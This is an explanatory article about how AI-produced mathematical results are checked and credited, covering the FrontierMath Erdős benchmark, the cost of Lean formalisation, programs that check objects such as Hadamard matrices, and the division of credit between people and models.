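Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. A low cost is a useful warning sign, but some cheap results are sound, such as the $4 disproof about prime factors. It is unclear how many of the 147 results are affected. DeepMind's team reports that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures its system had resolved and found no faulty translations, which is somewhat reassuring.

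Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, but that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős and the cost of writing proofs in Lean

In FrontierMath Erdős, each model gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

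The formal statements are probably more reliable than those in OEIS Open. Fifty came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which AI had translated. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts and that it is seeking further review. The weaker models' scores of zero are also somewhat reassuring, because a trivial loophole would probably have given at least one of them an easy success.

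A model may be able to solve more of these problems than a score of 3% suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts brought the total computing cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it tried the two conjectures it had resolved in the benchmark run, but on each of the other three it succeeded in only one of three or two of four attempts. The result of a single attempt per problem therefore depends a fair amount on luck.

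One of the additional successes was a disproof of Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and described as perhaps his first serious problem. Suppose we want n whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum, and we want the largest, N, to be as small as possible. The powers of two work, but for n = 4, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum than 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be as small a share of 2ⁿ as we like if n is large enough. The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405, so the result does not count towards the 3%.

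By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page of Adamczewski and Bloom's project. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. But 17 out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the solvers did not work under the same limits. Newer models may also have seen the published solutions in training, which will complicate future tests. To compare models fairly, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before the latest training cutoff among them.

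Requiring Lean also hides some mathematical ability. OpenAI's written proof for the unit distance problem is 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI. The written proof could cite a deep theorem, while the formal version had to prove that theorem because it was missing from Lean's library. A model with a $300 budget might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, and the benchmark would record the same failure as for a model that made no progress. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often value this highly.

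### Checking an object instead of a proof

Some problems ask for an object that a program can test directly, so the model doesn't need to write a proof. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For years nobody had found one with 668 rows, but a computer can check a candidate in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Invented theorems can't help a model here, because the program checks only the grid.

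This problem was in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the designers did not use Lean because they wanted to include problems that are hard to formalise and to measure mathematical ability separately from skill with Lean. They test each program on similar problems with known solutions.

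The approach has two main limits. A program that can confirm an object works usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, so a model that correctly proved one of them impossible would get no credit. Some programs also accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof.

The programs can also be faulty. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". One problem was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where it is not smooth. Epoch AI had noted in June that the program could not handle one of the methods described in the prompt, so a correct solution might have failed. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself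 once. A program can test such an algorithm only on particular knots, which cannot prove that it works on all of them.

### Who deserves the credit

None of these automatic checks can show who had the idea. If a model copied Richard Schwartz's argument about Möbius bands into Lean, the proof would pass even if it never mentioned him. Adamczewski says credit for each conjecture should go to whoever resolved it first, whether that was DeepMind's team or someone else, but people have to find earlier solutions themselves. Referees can judge credit and also whether a proof is readable, which Lean doesn't check. In First Proof's third batch, nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct, but about a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition.

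It can also be hard to divide the credit between people and a model. When a team solved a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, one author said the boundary between the human and AI reasoning was unclear. Epoch AI required unambiguous evidence that AI had contributed the core ideas, so in August it marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where people had guided the work but would probably not have succeeded without AI.
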